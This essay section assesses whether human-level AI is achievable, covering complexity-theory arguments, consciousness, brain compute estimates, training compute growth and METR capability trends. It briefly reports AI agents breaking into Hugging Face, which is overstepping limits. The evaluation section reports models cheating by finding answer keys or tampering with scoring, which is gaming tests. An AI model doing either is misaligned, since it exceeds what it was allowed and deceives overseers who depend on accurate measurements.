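van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation. They claim to prove something more practical, that nobody could build a human-like system by training it on data, because the amount of computing required would be astronomical.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. She wants a program A of limited size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would. Let B be the number of possible behaviours, B_s the number that a person might show in situation s, and ε a small margin. A succeeds if

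probability that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ B_s/B + ε

If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia would need to succeed only slightly more often than that, so she could still fail on most attempts.

The proof relies on an artificial puzzle. Someone provides examples, each a string of ones and zeros with a one-digit answer, and promises that either a small, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The puzzle is to decide which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that it is intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could keep up.

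When the number of steps grows this fast, a method soon becomes impractical. If n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30. At a billion billion steps per second, a computer would take 40,000 years to finish.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could use it to solve the puzzle by giving it the puzzle's examples, testing the resulting program on new ones, and seeing whether the program did better than chance. Since no fast method can solve the puzzle, Dr. Ingenia can't have one. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems are at best "decoys", which look human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough.

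Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including encryption-like patterns designed to be unlearnable. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every pattern of this kind. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern. A person playing chess, for example, almost always makes legal moves. Van Rooij and colleagues didn't show that this pattern is unlearnable.

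Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "correct labels for ImageNet" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label the photographs. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. But in 2012 the network AlexNet learned to label the photographs well. Sutskever was one of its three creators, according to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*.

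AlexNet succeeded partly because its design suited images. Machine-learning researchers call a built-in preference for some patterns an inductive bias. No bias suits every problem, but a good one can make a particular problem much easier. Guerzhoy says nobody knows whether a suitable bias exists for human-like behaviour in general. He doesn't claim that machines can learn such behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

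Someone might repair the proof by defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard enough to learn, but Guerzhoy thinks this would be very difficult. People can carry out any algorithm, including those used in encryption, but this may not make their behaviour hard to learn. They have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations, and a machine that could see the intermediate steps might learn the method easily.

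Guerzhoy raises another difficulty, arguing that evolution, a physical process on Earth, did produce creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable, either an almost impossibly unlikely event happened here, or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. Hirahara's result, like most in this field, depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption. Guerzhoy's argument isn't decisive, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, and it never had to copy an existing pattern of behaviour as Dr. Ingenia does.

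Dr. Ingenia's task also differs from the one that matters for capability, because she must imitate people, whereas a human-level machine only has to do their cognitive work at least as well. The best chess programs, for example, beat the best human players without playing like them.

### Understanding and experience

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would find natural. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

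The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and would still understand nothing. Philosophers continue to disagree, but the dispute hardly matters to what machines can do, because Searle stipulated that the room gives excellent answers. He didn't deny that brains are machines, but he thought they had biological powers that a program lacks.

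*Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) similarly argues that a Turing machine can't run awareness because awareness isn't an algorithm. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it again has no bearing on how machines behave. Landgrebe and Smith mix awareness with behaviour when they claim that machines will never have consciousness or a will. A machine may never have a will if that involves experience, but if it means pursuing a goal through obstacles, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face already had enough of it to cause trouble.

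In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together because they do in humans. He accepts that AI could become very intelligent without being conscious, but suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. Living things constantly maintain themselves, and in his view the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body. He also doubts that anyone can neatly separate the brain's computation from its living material, as one can separate a program from a laptop. Seth presents this view as plausible but unproven.

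A common reply is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person would behave as before and still insist on being conscious, and it would be odd if their experience had faded without their noticing. Seth answers that such perfect substitutes may be impossible, because a neuron's signals depend on its metabolism and much else inside the cell. That would make an exact copy of a brain much harder to build, but a machine can do cognitive work without being an exact copy.

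Conscious experience would matter to capability if it affected behaviour in a way that no unconscious process could. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they can't see part of the scene in front of them. When asked to guess, they can often point to an object there, but they seldom reach for it unprompted. Awareness may therefore help people act on their own initiative. It is doubtful that a machine would need awareness to do so, since chess programs plan far ahead and AI agents work for hours, and nobody has shown that either experiences anything.

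## How AI computing compares with the brain's

Even if a computer could in principle do everything the brain does, it might need to be faster than any computer people can build. Estimates of the speed required range from about 10^13 to 10^21 operations per second, a factor of 100 million.

### Counting the brain's signals

The simplest method is to count signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse travels along a fibre that branches out to many other neurons, and the junction with each of them is a synapse. In a footnote to his 2015 posts, Altman assumed that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that the average neuron fires 5 times a second. Each pulse reaches all of the neuron's outgoing synapses, so the number of events is

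100 trillion × 5 = 5 × 10^14 per second

A computer that used one FLOP for each event would need 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil also assumed 100 trillion connections, but with 200 calculations per second at each, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals crossing synapses. He thought neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 of these signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each, he estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought that learning would probably fit within the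 same range, and that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, would add little.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

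But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to different light, in addition to detecting edges and movement. Carlsmith estimated that neural networks which predict the retina's output in more detail use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling those figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. He counted this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because such networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

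The remaining two methods are less direct. One starts from the minimum energy a computer physically needs to erase information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10^21 eight-bit operations per second. This isn't a strict limit for the brain, which need not work through operations like a computer's. The other method, which Carlsmith mentioned only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information.

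In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He admits that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. He also leaves out memory, which can be the tighter limit. One researcher who simulated a brain didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to work out the brain's wiring again at every step.

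Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimates that the brain performs about 10^21 operations per second and considers that a lower bound. In his model, a single neuron resembles a small neural network, because the branches that receive its signals can produce pulses of their own. He also writes that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, at least fifty times Carlsmith's highest rate. If the brain's operations were like a computer's, Dettmers's estimate would put the brain at about the physical limit of efficiency.

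| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Altman, 2015 | Synapses × firing rate | 5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, undated essay | Synapses × a higher rate | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Dettmers | Each neuron as a small network | At least 10^21 |

Most of the disagreement is about how much of the brain's detail a computer must copy. Dettmers thinks it naive to expect a computer to do the brain's work with much less computation, because evolution has optimised the brain so thoroughly. However, evolution had to build brains out of living cells that grow and feed themselves, and it could never start again with a better design. Carlsmith found the arguments for needing less computation than his estimated range stronger than the arguments for needing more. The low estimates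 are more persuasive as estimates of how much computation is enough, but nobody can test any of the estimates until a machine does the brain's work.

### How the early forecasts fared

Moravec and Kurzweil used such estimates to predict when computers would catch up. Moravec wrote in 1998 that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected suitable computers in the 2020s. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a chip called the V100 cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 10^14 FLOP per second. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, the same computing power would have cost $1,000 around 2025, in line with Moravec's forecast.

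He had made an earlier forecast. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could do the job in about ten years. He also raised his estimate of the brain's power a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, was too optimistic in expecting $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. The V100 offered only 10^13 per $1,000, a thousandth as much. At Schmidhuber's rate, $1,000 would not buy 10^16 until about 2035. Kurzweil had assumed that growth would keep accelerating because the doubling time had shrunk from three years early in the twentieth century to one.

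Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec thought that hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient", according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), and expected the software to come from studying the brain in increasing detail. Instead, the software came mostly from training. Moravec had anticipated this, predicting that big computers "at the factory" would learn from large sets of examples and that manufacturers would copy the results into cheap robots.

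Yet he doubted that anybody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people are plentiful and cheap. Companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model because they can spread the cost over all its users.

### The growth of training compute

Training an AI system takes much more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, about a billion times as much. A computer fast enough to run a human-level program might therefore be far too slow to train one.

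OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase in that time. Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that this pace of growth would soon become unaffordable.

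Over a longer period, the compute used to train AI systems grew more slowly than OpenAI's estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined over a hundred notable systems. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in step with improvements in chips. It then doubled about every six months in the era of deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Around the end of 2015, large companies began to train a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time. From 2012 to 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months, which multiplies compute by about 1,500 over five years, compared with 200,000 at OpenAI's rate.

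Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the latest doubling time for the training compute of leading language models at 5.2 months, or fivefold growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers now publish little about training, so a larger run may already have taken place.

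Developers also get more out of each FLOP. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer needs only a 64th as much compute for the same result after four years. The reduction would be nearly 800-fold if the halving time were 5 months and about 11-fold if it were 14.

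Researchers calculate growth in "effective compute" by multiplying the growth in training compute by the gains from better algorithms. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 9-fold to 26-fold. This estimate is less reliable than the count of FLOP, because an algorithmic improvement that saves a lot of computing on a large model may save little on a small one.

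### A human upbringing in FLOP

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. If 10^15 FLOP per second matches the brain, bringing up a person takes about

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 20 times as much. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 is 500 times as much. The comparison changes a great deal with the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Thirty years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, compared with thirty years | Grok 4's training, compared with thirty years |
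|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 times | 50,000 times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | One fifth | 5 times |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

Grok 4's training computation exceeds the human total across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates. It falls far short of the total based on Dettmers's figure, but training runs growing fivefold a year would close a 2,000-fold gap in under five years. Dettmers thought supercomputers would probably not match the brain's speed until after 2080, because he expected slow progress in moving data between chips to hold them back.

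If the middle estimate is right, training GPT-4 took more operations than a brain performs during a human upbringing. GPT-4 was still not human-level, so that many operations are not sufficient. The comparison does make it harder to argue that a lack of computing power makes human-level AI impossible. If people found a way of learning as efficient as the brain's, they would probably already have enough hardware. With less efficient methods, they may still need much more computing power, and larger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models.

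The figure of 10^24 also leaves out everything before birth, including the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure and ways of learning a baby's brain starts with.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. Her lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP. Her evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestors' populations since neurons first appeared, about 10^41 FLOP.

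The estimates between these two are for a network that does about as much computing per second as the brain but learns as inefficiently as artificial networks do. Cotra gave them most of the weight, with only 5% for the lifetime anchor and 10% for evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford each amount of computing, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

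Going from Grok 4 to the evolution anchor would take a further 200-trillion-fold increase in training compute, or about 20 years at fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that spending on the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year. If a run costs $500 million now, 20 more years of such growth would raise the cost to about $20 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's annual economic output. Someone who believes in the evolution anchor must therefore expect either a long wait or much better algorithms.

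In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs doesn't tell us how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

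Moravec estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second, yet he calculated that people manage less than one per second when they do arithmetic. An AI could need vastly more operations than a person if its methods suit a task as badly as the brain suits long division, or far fewer if they suit the task better than the brain does.

Carlsmith makes a more modest claim for brain estimates. He compares the brain to an old bridge, whose bricks can be counted to show how many are enough to cross the river, though perhaps far fewer would do. This avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection, but knowing the number of bricks doesn't help anyone who can't design a bridge. The evolution anchor is a less secure upper limit than it looks because it covers only the animals' nervous systems. A computer copying evolution would also have to simulate the world they lived in. The anchors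 are useful mainly for showing how uncertain the compute requirement is, and are much less useful for choosing a date.

### Data and energy

People learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself. At an hour per game, a person playing nonstop would need 570 years to match that. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as many words. Counting words exaggerates the difference, because a child also learns from sight, sound and touch. Even so, people who grow up blind learn to speak and reason well, so seeing vast numbers of images can't be essential.

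A shortage of data could therefore hold AI back even if computing power kept growing. Developers can get round the shortage by letting the model practise tasks whose results a computer can check, such as those in Go, mathematics and programming. This is harder for skills such as managing people, where attempts are slow and nobody can score them automatically.

The brain also uses much less energy. At 20 watts, it consumes about 2 × 10^10 joules in thirty years. Recent AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule at full speed, so 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes at least 5 × 10^14 joules, some 25,000 times as much. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips are doing 500 times as many operations and using 50 times as much energy on each. If the brain's speed is only 10^13 FLOP per second, the chips are already twice as efficient per operation, but if it is 10^17, they are 5,000 times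 less efficient.

### Power, chips and money

Energy matters more as training runs get bigger. Spread over 100 days, those 5 × 10^14 joules require a steady 58 megawatts. A run 100 times as large would need 5.8 gigawatts, about as much as five or six large nuclear reactors produce. If runs keep growing fivefold a year, one that large is less than three years away. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed. Companies can also spread a run over several sites, but they then have to move huge amounts of data between them.

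Longer training runs would also reduce the power needed, but companies have already lengthened them a lot. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. A run that lasts too long produces an outdated model, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

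Predictions that chips will stop improving have a poor record. In the mid-1970s, engineers warned that parts 3 micrometres wide were close to the limit, and in 1996 newspapers and scientific magazines carried similar warnings about 0.1 micrometres. Moravec noted that progress sped up after the earlier warnings because manufacturers had a reason to use solutions already developed in laboratories. But a transistor can't be smaller than a few atoms. Dettmers expected this limit to begin slowing growth around 2025, and pointed out that a chip factory already cost $9 billion.

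The supply of chips may limit AI computing sooner than their size does. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. If both trends continued and runs stayed the same length, the share of new chips that the largest run occupies would double every year. If that share started at 2%, it would reach 64% after five years, and a year later the largest run would need more chips than were being sold.

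Epoch AI expects the leading companies to have a much larger share of the world's AI computing within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic changes in the economy. Investors might still pay if AI earned enough, but a few more doublings would take spending to a level no industry has ever reached.

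If human-level AI needs much more computing, slower growth in training compute would greatly delay it. Another thousandfold increase takes a little over four years at fivefold growth a year. If training compute went back to doubling every 20 months, as it did before 2010, the same increase would take nearly 17 years.

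## What capability trends show, and how well people have forecast them

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do, as opposed to how much computing goes into them, is the length of the tasks they can complete. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form:

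chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human working time, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any b, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

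A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what someone who knows the code well does in a day. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed or fail on many of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

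### From minutes to hours

METR (2026) re-estimated its series in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table uses those estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
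|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

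In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The rows up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

People quote very different doubling times from this series because they measure the trend from different starting years. The table below gives METR's figures. The last column shows when a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, if each rate continued.

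| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | A working year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | November 2027 |

Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months, including the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning as rapidly as they have been once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

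Part of the growth in AI time horizons since 2023 may come from the tasks used to measure them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this easier range. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already above it, and the horizon still doubled about every four months between that model and Claude Opus 4.5.

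The trend is also more reliable than any single value in it. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

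METR's measure is least precise for the most capable models. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest take.

### The Epoch index and two hard tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. A model scores higher if it does well on tests on which other models do poorly. The units are arbitrary, but the scores can be compared across models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

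Epoch AI puts the index's growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version has grown 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points one every 3.7 months. The two measures agree well, but both rely on tests with definite answers, so both could mislead about other kinds of work.

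Hard tests also stay hard for less time than they used to. François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored only about 5% on it in 2024. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98%, according to ARC Prize. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, stayed hard for about six months. The best score was 0.5% around its release in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September without the software that raised Astra's score to 99.9%.

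The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. This was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures.

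These results are strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined problems, but much weaker evidence of how far it is from human level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader assessment of ten cognitive domains, in which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5-era models did well at reading, writing and mathematics but badly at storing long-term memories.

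### What test scores leave out

METR chose self-contained tasks that a computer can score, but most jobs involve other people, unclear instructions and results that no program can check. When METR had people judge the whole result instead of scoring it automatically, the agents did substantially worse. For example, a program might pass every automated test and still be too badly written to use.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas beyond programming, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer software. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons grow at the same rate everywhere, a type of task whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than another's needs about ten doublings to reach the other's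 current level. That would take a little over three years if horizons double every four months, and nearly six years if they double every seven.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

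Models can also get full marks by cheating, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the scoring. METR searches for such runs automatically and has several people review any that look suspicious. In June 2026 it could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to cheating. As models get better at finding loopholes, a rising score becomes harder to interpret.

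Capability also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts it with temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount of heat however hot it already is. One more point on a benchmark need not be the same amount of progress each time, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" depend on the scale used. For example, a person who can manage a three-month project isn't three times as capable as one who can manage a one-month project, but O'Neill and colleagues take a seven-month doubling of task length to mean that AI becomes over three times "more capable" each year.

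### Work inside the AI companies

Data on real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed research tasks for the company's staff without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

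Naam uses the company data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous or impossible instructions. Google's figure is about nine minutes. METR horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Expertise could explain part of this gap, because an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. Even after a tenfold adjustment, OpenAI's figure would be less than a third of the expected length.

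Naam also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But agents in October completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than agents in March had completed two-to-four-hour tasks. If the tasks were comparable, the length agents could handle at a success rate below 80% more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegated as the agents improved, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

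Both findings can be right if the difficulty of the tasks agents can do is increasing faster than their reliability. An employer who has to check all of an agent's work gains little if it fails half the time, but a hacker who can run it repeatedly may need it to succeed only once.

It is less clear whether progress itself has sped up recently. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its own rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion after an eleven-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed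 most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research.

METR's study included unreleased models, which earlier estimates had left out. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up and warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. The Epoch index, which follows the best public model from any company, shows nothing close to a doubling of the pace so far. METR's finding is therefore an important sign from one company, but not yet evidence that the whole field is moving twice as fast.

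### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. He published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 13% | 50% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57% | 68% |
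| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters had not expected AI to reach 50% on the mathematics test until 2025. Their forecasts were good for video and slightly too optimistic for altered images, so the forecasters weren't biased against AI in general. They did not foresee the rapid improvement in language models.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a larger tournament in 2022. It included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier contests. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk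 Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that, across four AI benchmarks, the experts had on average given the actual outcome a 25% chance and the superforecasters about 10%. On these questions, general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI, but even the experts thought the actual outcomes unlikely.

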